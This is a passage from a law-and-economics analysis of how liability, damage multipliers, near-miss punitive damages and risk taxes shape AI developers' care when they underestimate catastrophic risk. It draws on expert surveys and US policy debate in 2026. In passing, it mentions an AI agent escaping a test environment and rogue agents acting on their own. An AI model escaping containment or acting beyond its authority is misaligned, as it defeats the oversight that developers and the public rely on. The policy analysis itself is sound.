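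Three surveys allow a comparison with wider groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the exact question and results from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts that the LEAP panel made in May and June 2026. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who answered in three rounds in late 2025 and could revise their answers after seeing each other's reasons.

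| Who | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" from future AI advances, no date given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity within five years, if AI progress is slow | Median 1% by 2050, 2% by 2100 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | The same catastrophe, if AI progress is rapid | Median 5% by 2050, 10% by 2100 |
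| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI-driven event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050 | Median 62% |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | The same event | Median 70% |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable social harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years, with no new safeguards | Mean 21.5% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | Over 10% |

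Hubinger's estimate of the probability of extinction within a decade is more than twice the probability that the median LEAP expert, even assuming rapid AI progress, gives to a tenth of humanity dying by 2050. The gap is striking because extinction is a worse event and has less time to happen.

The outside estimates are also hard to reconcile. LEAP experts gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050 and thought that, if one came, there was a one-in-four chance it would come by 2031. Together, these figures imply roughly a 15% chance by 2031 of an event that need kill only 50 people to count. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a higher probability, over a slightly shorter period, to harm from just one of 24 types of AI risk, although they could also count social harms such as the collapse of democratic institutions. Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures summarise belief and are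 not calibrated frequencies.

A few quotations also don't show what developers' employees think on average. People who are alarmed have more reason to speak up, and reporters have more reason to quote them. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) collected 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, under a statement that there is "a real risk" of AI development outrunning human control. But these employees chose to sign, so they may not be representative either, and the statement gives no probability.

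A fairer test would ask the same question of outsiders and a random sample of developers' staff. LEAP comes close, but when it began, only 20 of its 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Its early surveys found no systematic difference between industry experts and the rest, but they asked mostly about the speed and effects of AI progress, so they could easily have missed a difference over catastrophic risk.

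Some people suspect that the warnings are advertising. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Hubinger spoke, and Matthew Hill, chief executive of Britain's Chartered Insurance Institute, suggested to Sellers that the 10% figure "could just be linked to their forthcoming IPO". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before any Anthropic shares would have vested, so Coxon had little to gain. That defence doesn't cover Hubinger, who still works there. But telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its future product would be unlikely to help sell shares, and a plaintiff's lawyer could quote it in court.

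The belief ratio that matters for liability depends on how risky the people who approve a release think that particular system is, so the warnings don't establish it even if they are sincere. Hubinger was talking about a future superintelligence that any company might build, and considers the risk from present models low. The evaluation group METR tentatively agreed about present models in its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report. A company that is pessimistic about the technology's future can still underestimate the risk of its next release.

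### Seeing the danger and going ahead

A developer's leaders may keep building AI even if they believe there is a 10% chance of catastrophe. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* calls the situation a trap, in which stopping "hands the frontier to whoever is least worried about it".

Suppose a developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it continues and 9.9% if it stops, because its rivals would carry on. It can honestly tell the public that the risk is 10% while attributing only 0.1 percentage points of it to its own choice. If it thinks its rivals are more careless, it may conclude that stopping would make the world more dangerous. In Tan's model of the race, both players deploy even though neither underestimates the danger.

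Money can have the same effect. Axios reported that the share sale could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. A company worth that much, with a 10% chance of destroying itself and everyone else, would expect to lose $200 billion of its own value. If leaving the race would cost it $1 trillion, half its value, its shareholders would be financially better off if it continued. Because nobody would be left to sue, this is the most extreme form of the judgment-proof problem.

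In both cases, the developer already accepts that the danger is great, so a better estimate of it would not change the decision. A developer with a low θ needs to learn more about the danger, while one caught in a race needs its rivals to be bound by the same limits. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) describes companies continuing at full speed even as they practically beg for regulation or a global pause. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow the whole field, because each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

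The argument for staying in the race depends on each developer's belief that it is more careful than the others, and that belief deserves suspicion. Five companies can all believe this, but at most one can be right. An outsider who compared them might persuade the other four that they don't have this reason to continue, but the safest company would still have it.

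## Can courts correct the error with another rule or larger damages?

If a developer's estimate of the risk is too low, a court might use a better one. Courts already do something like this under negligence, because a judge or jury decides how much care was reasonable, whatever the developer believed. Alternatively, a court could let the developer decide how much care to take, but raise the damages until even an optimistic developer takes the danger seriously.

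### A standard that the court sets

In the running example, a court that estimates the risk correctly requires the developer to spend $1.61 billion on care. If the developer spends less and an accident happens, it owes the full $500 billion.

A developer with θ = 0.5 complies with the standard because doing so costs $1.61 billion, while it expects ignoring the standard to cost $1.92 billion in total. Under strict liability, it would have spent only $0.92 billion on precautions.

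This works only if the developer takes the threat of damages seriously enough. In billions of dollars, the developer expects falling short to cost ln(5θ) + 1 and compliance to cost ln 5, so it will fall short if θ is below 1/*e*, or about 0.37. A developer with θ = 0.3 would spend $0.41 billion on care and risk a lawsuit, because it expects a total cost of $1.41 billion, compared with $1.61 billion for compliance.

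The table compares the net gain or loss to everyone under the two rules, for a system worth $2 billion, which nobody should release, and one worth $4 billion, which is worth releasing with proper care.

| Belief ratio θ | $2 billion system, strict liability | $2 billion system, negligence | $4 billion system, strict liability | $4 billion system, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | −$0.61 billion | $1.39 billion | $1.39 billion |
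| 0.8 | $0 | −$0.61 billion | $1.36 billion | $1.39 billion |
| 0.5 | −$0.92 billion | −$0.61 billion | $1.08 billion | $1.39 billion |
| 0.3 | −$1.74 billion | −$1.74 billion | $0.26 billion | $0.26 billion |
| 0.1 | −$3 billion | −$3 billion | −$1 billion | −$1 billion |

For the $4 billion system, negligence is never worse than strict liability and is sometimes a good deal better. For the $2 billion system, negligence helps only when θ is between about 0.37 and 0.54. Above that range, strict liability would have kept the developer out of the market, but under negligence the developer complies and deploys because it no longer bears the remaining $1 billion of expected harm. Below 0.37, the choice of rule makes no difference.

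Joshua Teitelbaum argued in 2007 that negligence is more robust than strict liability to ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the odds themselves, which leaves room for optimism or pessimism. In the example, this holds for care. Under strict liability, any change in θ changes how much a developer spends on care if it deploys, whereas under negligence, every developer above the threshold spends the same amount.

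The court can get the risk wrong too. A developer complies only if its own estimate of the risk is at least roughly 37% of the court's. Suppose a cautious court puts the probability at twice its true value and demands $2.30 billion of care. The developer with θ = 0.5 now finds it cheaper to fall short, so the stricter standard reduces its spending on care from $1.61 billion to $0.92 billion.

A court could also be too relaxed, especially if its experts share the industry's views. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that former employees of the leading developers founded and largely staff many of the independent organisations that test AI models. These organisations need the developers' permission to run their tests, and some of their experts may still own shares in those developers.

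Limited assets make the threshold harder to reach. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk of catastrophe, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1%. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives a firm facing insolvency a reason to choose the advanced or comprehensive programme.

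A developer that estimated the risk accurately would pay $50 million for the advanced programme to escape liability, because the basic one would cost it $60 million, counting a 1% chance of losing everything. It would not pay $200 million for the comprehensive programme, which is best for society. If it thought accidents were half as likely as they are, the basic programme would seem to cost only $35 million, so the developer would not buy the advanced one either.

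### Proving a breach

These calculations assume that an injured person can show what the developer should have done. Gabriel Weil doubts this for AI, because nobody yet knows how to make the most advanced systems safe. Weil, quoted by Ramakrishnan, argues that some failures come from behaviour "that current science cannot predict or prevent". In such cases a court cannot identify a reasonable precaution that the developer should have taken, and the standard will not influence a developer that expects to win them.

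Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a system with a large remaining danger can itself be careless. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 British case about a cricket ball that hit a passer-by, Lord Reid said that if a ground is too dangerous for cricket, people should not play there. Ramakrishnan also found no lawsuit in which an AI developer argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

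If courts followed Ramakrishnan, they could find a developer negligent for deciding to deploy, which ordinary negligence usually doesn't cover. But the developer would still underestimate the risk. If courts would find it negligent just for releasing the $2 billion system, it could not avoid liability by taking precautions, so it would face the same incentives as under strict liability. With θ = 0.8 it would not release the system, but with θ = 0.5 it would release it with only $0.92 billion of precautions.

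An injured person must also show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury. If courts applied this requirement strictly, they would award damages only for accidents that proper care would have prevented, and negligence would lose its advantage. In the running example, proper care still leaves $1 billion of expected harm. A careless developer would not pay for that part, so its expected cost would be

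*x* + θ(5*e*^(−*x*) − 1).

With θ = 0.5, the lowest value is $1.42 billion, less than the $1.61 billion cost of compliance. A developer with any θ below 1 would now fall short of the standard and take the same care as under strict liability, because falling slightly short no longer exposes it to damages for every accident.

In practice, American courts often relax the requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act was negligent because it raised the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happened, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan would also let juries infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's suicide. Both inferences would help injured people win and give developers a stronger reason to comply.

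### Multiplying the damages

Larger damages look like a more direct remedy. If a developer counts only θ of the expected harm, a court could divide the damages by θ. Its expected cost becomes

*x* + θ*p*(*x*)(*h*/θ) = *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*,

which is the true social cost. A developer with θ = 0.5 would owe $1 trillion for a $500 billion accident. It would then spend $1.61 billion on care if it deployed, and it would correctly withhold the $2 billion system.

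Multiplying damages works only if the developer has at least *h*/θ to lose. At θ = 0.1, that is $5 trillion, which no firm could pay. A developer with $200 billion cannot pay even the ordinary damages, so multiplying them has no effect on it. A developer that could pay $2 trillion would bear a fourfold increase in full, which is enough to correct a belief ratio of 0.25 but not one of 0.1.

A single multiplier would also apply to developers that judge the risk correctly. If damages were doubled, an accurate developer would spend $2.30 billion on care for the $4 billion system, wasting about $0.19 billion. It would also withhold a $3 billion system, even though releasing that system with proper care would produce a net gain of $0.39 billion. A developer with θ = 0.1 would still spend nothing on care and release the $2 billion system. With tenfold damages, the accurate developer would not release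 even the $4 billion system.

Courts could try to set a different damages multiplier for each developer, but they would have to know both the true probability of harm and what the developer believed it was. The obvious evidence of that belief is the developer's own risk assessments. If a low estimate led to higher damages, a developer would have a reason to record a high one, whatever its executives thought. Under present law it has the opposite incentive, because a high estimate could help a plaintiff show that it acted recklessly.

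Once a developer treats the remaining probability of harm as zero, even multiplying damages by a thousand would make no difference, because the developer expects never to pay them.

Damage multipliers make more sense when injurers often escape being sued than when they underestimate risk. If courts hold a careless company liable only half the time, doubling the damages makes up for it, and courts may be able to estimate that fraction from past cases. They have no past cases from which to estimate a developer's error about the probability of an unprecedented disaster.

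### Damages as a bet between people who disagree

Franzoni also recommends damages above the harm when the injurer is the optimist, but partly for a different reason. In the model, the injurer believes the probability of an accident is *p*_I(*x*), and the victim believes it is *p*_V(*x*). The injurer pays *c*(*x*) for care and, under strict liability, owes damages *d*. Adding the two parties' expected costs, each by its own beliefs, gives

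*c*(*x*) + *p*_V(*x*)*h* + [*p*_I(*x*) − *p*_V(*x*)]*d*.

If the parties agree about the probability, the last term disappears and damages should equal the harm. If the injurer is more optimistic, the last term is negative, and larger damages make both parties better off by their own estimates of the risk. Suppose outsiders put the chance of an accident at 0.2% and the developer at 0.1%. A promise to pay an extra $1 billion after an accident is worth $2 million to the outsiders, but the developer expects it to cost $1 million. Franzoni compares the extra damages to a lottery ticket that the victim values more than it costs the injurer.

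Damages should not rise without limit, because they also affect care. Once damages exceed the harm, victims expect to profit from an accident, so they lose when the injurer prevents one. The best level of damages balances this loss against the gain from shifting the risk. In the running example, if outsiders know the true probability, Franzoni's formula gives *h*/θ, or $1 trillion when θ = 0.5. This matches the multiplier above because of the example's cost curve, and would not in general.

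Franzoni's preference for strict liability seems to conflict with Teitelbaum's case for negligence. In Franzoni's model, however, negligence leaves the remaining risk with victims, who fear it more than the injurer does. Strict liability moves that risk to the injurer, and the lawmaker can raise damages to improve care. Franzoni notes that a very optimistic injurer might prefer to be negligent, as developers below 0.37 do in the example, but sets this case aside because a lawmaker would then choose strict liability anyway.

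The benefit from shifting risk depends on treating both beliefs as legitimate. Franzoni assumes that they are reasonable, that the lawmaker knows them and that nobody can manipulate them. If the developer is simply wrong, the extra $1 million in the example is the gain from a bet that one side has misjudged, rather than new wealth, and the real benefit to society is the additional care. A government would also have to decide which belief to accept.

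Franzoni addresses the worry about betting with a stricter test, under which a change counts as an improvement only if it would still make both parties better off if they shared some single belief. Most of the model's results pass. Very large damages may fail, because they can lead an injurer to spend more on care than any belief about the risk would justify.

Franzoni mentions AI as a case where the public may reasonably be more sceptical than producers, and argues that generous damages could then benefit both consumers and industry. This is plausible for a faulty household robot but much less so for a catastrophe, because victims who die cannot collect damages and the developer may be bankrupt and unable to pay survivors.

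### Charging for near misses

In the AXRP interview, Weil suggests punitive damages, which are damages above the victim's actual loss, for accidents that could have gone much worse. After a small accident, a jury would estimate the risk the developer had taken of causing a catastrophe too large to compensate, and charge the developer for part of that risk. The developer would pay before such a catastrophe happened, while a court could still collect the money.

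Suppose that in the running example nobody could sue after the $500 billion disaster, but that near misses are ten times as likely. Without precautions, there is a 10% chance of a near miss, and the same precautions reduce both risks in proportion. If courts charge $50 billion for each near miss, the expected charge is

10*p*(*x*) × $50 billion = *p*(*x*) × $500 billion.

This equals the expected harm from the disaster, and a company with $50 billion could pay it.

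The developer no longer has to estimate how often a near miss would turn into a disaster, because the court has already included that probability in the charge. But the developer still has to forecast how often near misses will happen. If its estimate is φ times the true frequency, it minimises *x* + φ*p*(*x*)*h*, and there is still a residual wedge, with φ in place of θ.

This can still be a large improvement. Suppose a developer thinks near misses are half as common as they are, and that each is a fifth as likely to become a disaster as it really is, so its belief ratio for the disaster itself is 0.1. Under ordinary strict liability, even with full payment, it would spend nothing on care and produce a net loss of $3 billion on the $2 billion system. With Weil's damages, only the error about near misses matters, so it would spend $0.92 billion on care and the net loss would also be $0.92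 billion.

Developers can also learn from near misses. If each release had a 10% chance of a near miss, fifty releases would almost certainly produce at least one, whereas a disaster with a 1% chance per release would probably not happen in fifty. A developer that badly underestimated the chance of near misses would therefore soon be paying damages for them. But the prospect of those damages would hardly affect a developer that expected a catastrophe to come without warning, or did not believe in catastrophe at all.

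The amounts could still be enormous. Weil imagines an accident showing that the developer had run a 0.01% risk of a million deaths and a 0.0001% risk of human extinction. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, mentions that American regulators value a life at about $10 million. At that value, the expected harm is $1 billion from the first risk and $80 billion from the second, without counting future generations. The damages would be affordable only if near misses were common. If the developer's release had only a 10% chance of producing a near miss that courts could punish, the damages for one would have to be $810 billion.

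The small accidents also have to resemble the catastrophe. Otherwise, a developer facing heavy damages for visible small accidents might suppress them without making a large one less likely. Weil would therefore impose larger damages when the precautions that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. A developer would pay little or nothing extra if its chatbot gave bad tax advice, but might pay a great deal extra if its AI agent escaped a test environment.

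Juries would have to estimate all this after hearing from rival experts. Weil argues that juries' estimates need not be precise as long as they are not biased in one direction, because a developer deciding whether to take a risk responds to the average award it expects. That is right if juries' errors are random. But the risk estimates of the worried experts and sceptical forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise differed by a factor of more than 160, and a jury that believed the sceptics would impose almost nothing.

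The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a formula that would raise damages based on how many warning signs from a checklist an accident met. Weil considers this arbitrary because many of the signs are matters of degree and all would count equally. But a formula would make awards easier to predict, and developers can respond only to damages they can foresee.

American law would have to change before courts could do any of this. Courts now generally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and the Constitution limits how far those damages can exceed compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards much beyond nine times the compensation would be acceptable. A $50 billion charge for a near miss that did $1 billion of damage would far exceed that ratio. Legislators could drop the recklessness requirement, but they couldn't override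 the constitutional limit.

Filan asked Weil about companies whose leaders don't believe in catastrophic risk and have no reason to change their minds. Weil agreed that this was a fair criticism of liability alone, but said compulsory insurance would bring in a more cautious decision-maker.

### Liability can discourage investigation

Larger damages may also make a developer's estimates worse by discouraging it from testing for risks. Ramakrishnan points to lawsuits over toxic substances, where plaintiffs used tests as evidence that a product caused the harm and that its maker knew. Evidence that a company consciously disregarded a danger can expose it to punitive damages. In other dangerous industries, regulators offset this disincentive by requiring tests or disclosure, but Ramakrishnan finds no comparable system for AI.

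Strict liability would solve only part of the problem, because knowing about a danger could still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Plaintiffs would also still have to prove which system hurt them. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer choosing whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it on their own computers. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can keep records of how people use it. Publishing the weights makes misuse more likely, but also makes it harder for the victim of a cyberattack to prove that the attacker used that model.

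A developer with θ = 0.5 already undervalues looking for danger, and the fear that its findings will appear in court gives it another reason not to look. Its estimate may then stay low. Weil's near-miss damages could add to this effect, because an internal memo about a possible catastrophe would help a jury set the amount.

Ramakrishnan's evidence comes mainly from other industries and from reasoning about incentives, so the size of the effect on AI companies is unknown. Some incentives have the opposite effect. Under a negligence rule, a company can defend itself with a record of careful testing, as OpenAI did when the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued it. Developers also publish a lot of alarming research about their own models.

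Ramakrishnan suggests increasing damages when a developer that caused harm had not hired credible independent investigators, or had failed to look for such harm and disclose it. He also suggests making the developer's directors personally liable for some catastrophes. These penalties would give developers a reason to learn more, but would apply only after a successful lawsuit. A developer that underestimated the chance of an accident by a factor of ten would underestimate the expected penalty by the same factor.

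Ramakrishnan concludes that liability cannot be the main safeguard and that the law must require developers to investigate risks under independent supervision. In 2024, Ramakrishnan had written in *The Wall Street Journal* that it might be too early for direct regulation and that the government should build on tort law instead. Ramakrishnan now says that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging while understanding of AI safety remains at an early stage.

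### The American debate in late 2026

The Trump administration has moved towards the view that Ramakrishnan gave up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that AI companies should get no exemption from liability (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A week later, he said the government would not act as a "liability shield" for them (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

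By October, the policy was to rely on existing law rather than a new statute. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argue that current liability laws would work better than new rules. President Trump has said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On October 9, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but did not specify the consequences of failing to do so.

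Existing law leaves large gaps. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an AI agent acts on its own. Courts have also not settled how to divide responsibility between the company that built a model and the business that used it. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

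It is also unclear when a plaintiff can use product liability law, which sometimes does not require proof of carelessness. In a 2025 case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot as a product, but Ramakrishnan describes the wider question as unsettled. Product liability law generally covers only things a company has sold or distributed. It would not apply if someone stole a model from the developer's computers and used it to kill people, although negligence law might.

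Bessent told Congress that making creators liable is the "best way to guarantee safety". Clearer law could correct a developer's mistaken belief that it would win in court, but not its mistakes about the technology.

Members of Congress have proposed different liability rules. The Hawley–Murphy bill would hold developers liable if they failed to place reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, a standard that resembles negligence. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is closer to strict liability. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Plaintiffs would then not have to prove a breach, but developers would still rely on their own estimates of how likely harm was.

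*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate Senate draft that would combine a duty of care with a federal power to block unsafe models, and would override state AI laws. Weil has warned that courts sometimes read new regulation as replacing the right to sue, and wants such legislation to preserve that right explicitly. This matters because most American tort law is state law. Some states are also considering their own liability rules. EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* describes a proposal to hold chatbot providers strictly liable.

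Democrats began preparing bills on company liability and on independent testing of advanced systems after winning both houses of Congress in November, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). They take control in January 2027, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

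## Does a tax on risk avoid the problem?

Under liability, a developer deciding whether to release a system has to guess whether it will ever have to pay for an accident. A tax can remove that guesswork if it is due at release, but this helps only if the amount is based on someone else's estimate of the risk. Several charges that resemble a risk tax fail at least one of these conditions.

### Four ways to set the bill

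The developer with a belief ratio of 0.1 spends nothing on care under strict liability and releases even the $2 billion system. Suppose a tax replaces its liability.

A tax equal to the damage and payable only after an accident works like strict liability, except that the Treasury receives the money instead of the victims. Economists often treat charges before and after the harm as interchangeable, but they are not equivalent when the developer thinks disaster is less likely than the government does. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, set aside taxes paid after a disaster, partly because the analysis would be "essentially identical" to that of taxes paid beforehand. That is true in their model, where firms and the government agree about the probability of disaster.

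Collecting the tax in advance doesn't help if the government relies on the developer's own risk assessment. An honest developer with θ = 0.1 would report $0.5 billion of expected harm from the unprotected system. Spending $1 billion on precautions would cut its tax by only $0.32 billion, so it would take no precautions. A dishonest developer would report even less harm. The government could audit the reports or reward accurate forecasts, but even an honest report would include the developer's underestimate of the risk.

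A flat tax of $3 billion per model would improve on liability by stopping the release of the $2 billion system, however little its developer worried about accidents. But the tax gives developers no reason to take care, so the developer of a $4 billion system would deploy it without precautions, at an expected net loss to society of $1 billion. A flat tax above $4 billion would prevent that release, but it would also prevent a careful release and lose the $1.39 billion gain from it.

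The best design is a tax that an outsider calculates in advance and that falls as care rises. The developer might think the amount absurd, since it believes that a well-guarded system does $0.1 billion of expected harm and the government wants $1 billion. It would buy the precautions anyway, because they cost $1.61 billion and cut its tax by $4 billion. In general, if *q*(*x*) is the outside estimate of the accident probability, the developer minimises

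*x* + *q*(*x*)*h*,

and θ no longer appears. The table shows what the developer with θ = 0.1 does under each tax.

| Tax | Care if it deploys | Tax it expects to pay if it deploys | Net result, $2 billion system | Net result, $4 billion system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full damage, after an accident | $0 | $0.5 billion | −$3 billion | −$1 billion |
| Developer's own estimate, in advance | $0 | $0.5 billion | −$3 billion | −$1 billion |
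| Flat $3 billion | $0 | $3 billion | $0 (not deployed) | −$1 billion |
| Outside estimate, falling with care | $1.61 billion | $1 billion | $0 (not deployed) | $1.39 billion |

The outside tax works this well only if it replaces liability. If the developer also owed damages, it would count the expected harm 1 + θ times, and its beliefs would matter again. An accurate developer would count the harm twice and take too much care. The government could compensate victims from the tax revenue instead of the developer paying them. If the tax were $1 billion per well-guarded release and one such release in 500 caused a $500 billion disaster, the fund would break even on average, but it would be nearly empty if a disaster happened early.

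### Taxing computing power

The AI taxes under discussion in the United States look more like the flat tax. Faivre and Cen list a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, and a Virginia tax on the electricity that data centres use. Neither tax would fall if a developer tested its model more thoroughly. Such taxes have a political advantage because Congress can pass major tax legislation by simple majority, while most other laws need enough votes to overcome a filibuster. One disadvantage is that companies may move their computing abroad.

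A tax on computing power might not make the remaining systems safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models rival developers that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. A tax raises the price, so they buy less for both purposes. When safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them, the effect on risk depends on how much better performance damages safety. The tax reduces the risk if doubling a system's performance would cut its odds of staying safe by more than half, increases the risk if it would cut them by less than half, and has no effect if it would cut them by exactly half. However, the developers in the model can't leave the race, so the model omits the main benefit of a flat tax, which is that some systems are never released.

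Adding a flat tax to strict liability would give developers some reason to take care, but no single amount would work for every developer. With θ = 0.1, a developer under strict liability expects to make $1.5 billion from the harmful $2 billion system, so only a tax of at least $1.5 billion would keep that system off the market. A tax that large would also stop an accurate developer from releasing the useful $4 billion system, from which it expects to make $1.39 billion.

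An obvious fix would be to exempt computing power used for safety research. But according to Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, officials can measure computing power but can't easily tell safety research from research that makes models more capable. Some research does both. A developer that thought safety work pointless would have a strong incentive to relabel its ordinary research as safety research. Gan also mentions that the economist Charles Jones asked in 2025 whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. That would pay for precautions that an optimistic developer wouldn't buy, although someone would still have to get the developer to use the results.

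### What the developer would lose itself

Even a perfect tax on harm to outsiders leaves the developer to judge its own losses. Suppose the accident in the running example would cost the developer $100 billion, on top of the $500 billion of damage to others. Without precautions, the accident has a 1% chance of happening, so the developer's own expected loss is $1 billion. At θ = 0.1, it counts only $0.1 billion of this.

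The developer now minimises *x* + 5.1*e*^(−*x*), while the true total cost is *x* + 6*e*^(−*x*). It spends $1.63 billion on care instead of $1.79 billion, which raises the true total cost by only about $14 million. It would also release a system worth $2.7 billion, at an expected net loss of about $0.11 billion.

The mistake is much more expensive for a company with more to lose. If an accident would wipe out $2 trillion of the developer's own value, its true expected loss without precautions is $20 billion, but it counts only $2 billion. It would spend $1.95 billion on care instead of the optimal $3.22 billion, and release the $4 billion system at an expected net loss of $1.52 billion. The tax covers the expected harm to outsiders, so this loss falls on the company's shareholders, and some governments might consider it a matter for them.

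Economists call a cost that people impose on themselves by mistake an internality. *Energy Policy with Externalities and Internalities* (Allcott, Mullainathan and Taubinsky, 2014) studies car buyers who underestimate what they will spend on fuel. A tax set to cover only the damage from pollution also pushes these buyers towards the efficient cars they would have wanted if they had estimated their fuel costs correctly. In the paper's simulations, this benefit could more than double the gains from a carbon tax. The developer with $100 billion at stake benefits in a similar way. Under strict liability, it would take no care and face an expected loss of $1 billion itself, most of which it would not notice. The outside tax makes it buy precautions that cut this loss to $0.2 billion.

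To remove the rest of the mistake, the government would have to charge more than the harm to outsiders. Guerreiro and colleagues derive the extra amount, which is the part of its own expected loss that the developer overlooks. In the example with $100 billion at stake, the tax on the unprotected system would rise from $5 billion to $5.9 billion for a developer with θ = 0.1, and would stay at $5 billion for an accurate one. The government would therefore need to know each developer's θ. A developer that had to state its beliefs would claim to be very worried, because worried developers pay less. (If the whole tax depended on its own risk estimate, it would have the opposite incentive and claim to see no danger.)

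Farhi and Gabaix (2020), in *Optimal Taxation with Behavioral Agents*, develop a general theory of taxes for people who misperceive costs. A pollution tax should be higher if people give it too little attention, but one rate can't suit people who differ in how attentive they are, and a direct limit on quantity may then work better. Developers would probably read their tax bills closely, but they differ in how badly they misjudge their own losses, so a uniform surcharge has the same problem.

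Optimism distorts testing even under an outside tax. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, the tax on a wide release depends on what a small trial reveals. An optimistic developer expects good news and a low tax, so it overvalues the trial and exposes too many people. If the chance of learning anything rises with the square root of the number of participants, a developer that expects twice the true benefit from the results will run a trial four times too large. Correcting this would take another surcharge, which again depends on beliefs the government can't observe.

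### If a regulator could measure the risk

Weil used to advocate a carbon tax but argues in the AXRP interview that a similar tax would suit AI poorly. Someone harmed by climate change would have to sue practically the whole world, while an AI accident will usually trace back to a particular system. Two AI systems of the same size can also differ greatly in how dangerous they are, unlike two tons of carbon dioxide. Weil would like to tax misalignment, the tendency of a system to pursue goals its developers did not intend, but thinks nobody can yet measure it before release. Weil adds that a regulator that could measure it could just decide whether to allow the release.

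Weil's last point holds only if the regulator also knows what the system is worth. Suppose it knows the risk exactly but can't tell a $2 billion system from a $4 billion one, and thinks them equally likely. If it bans both, there is no gain. If it permits both on condition that the developer spends $1.61 billion on care, the average gain is $0.39 billion. With the outside tax, the average gain is $0.70 billion, because the developer knows what its system is worth and releases it only if that exceeds $2.61 billion. Weil concedes that a tax might still be useful when the benefits are uncertain. A tax also lets the developer look for cheaper precautions, as long as the assessor recognises them.

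Weil is right when the regulator knows the benefits. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the regulator knows what users gain from a system, and developers don't choose how much care to take. The best tax on a wide release is then either zero or the system's entire price, which amounts to permitting or forbidding the release.

Weil's doubt about measurement is harder to answer, but the estimate doesn't have to be exact. The next table shows the net result of an outside tax when the assessor gets the risk wrong by the same factor at every level of care. If we ignore the developer's own losses, the results are the same for every θ.

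| Outside estimate divided by true risk | $2 billion system | $4 billion system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −$3 billion | −$1 billion |
| 0.5 | −$0.92 billion | $1.08 billion |
| 1 | $0 | $1.39 billion |
| 2 | $0 | $1.20 billion |
| 10 | $0 | $0 |

For a developer with θ = 0.1, a tax based on an assessor's estimate works far better than strict liability, even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of two in either direction. A tenfold overestimate is still better than strict liability, because it stops both releases and so avoids the losses. But if the developer judges the risk correctly, the assessor's errors can only make things worse. The case for the tax therefore depends on the assessor's estimate being closer to the truth than the developer's. Later sections discuss how outsiders might make such estimates.

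A more serious problem arises if the assessor is wrong about which precautions work. Suppose it gives full credit for safeguards that have no effect. The developer of the $4 billion system spends $1.61 billion on them, pays a $1 billion tax and deploys, and the true expected harm is still $5 billion. The net loss is $2.61 billion, compared with $1 billion if the developer had faced strict liability with θ = 0.1 and bought no safeguards. Under liability, a developer has no reason to buy a precaution it knows to be useless. This supports Weil's main reason for preferring liability, which is that it leaves the search for effective precautions to the companies, which have most of the expertise.

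### Different taxes for different uses

The danger may depend on how people use a technology as well as on how its developer built it. Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy in which each sector chooses when to adopt a powerful new technology. A disaster may lie ahead, but it becomes less likely the longer none happens. If it happens, some sectors cannot go back to the old technology. Firms bear only part of the damage, so they adopt too early.

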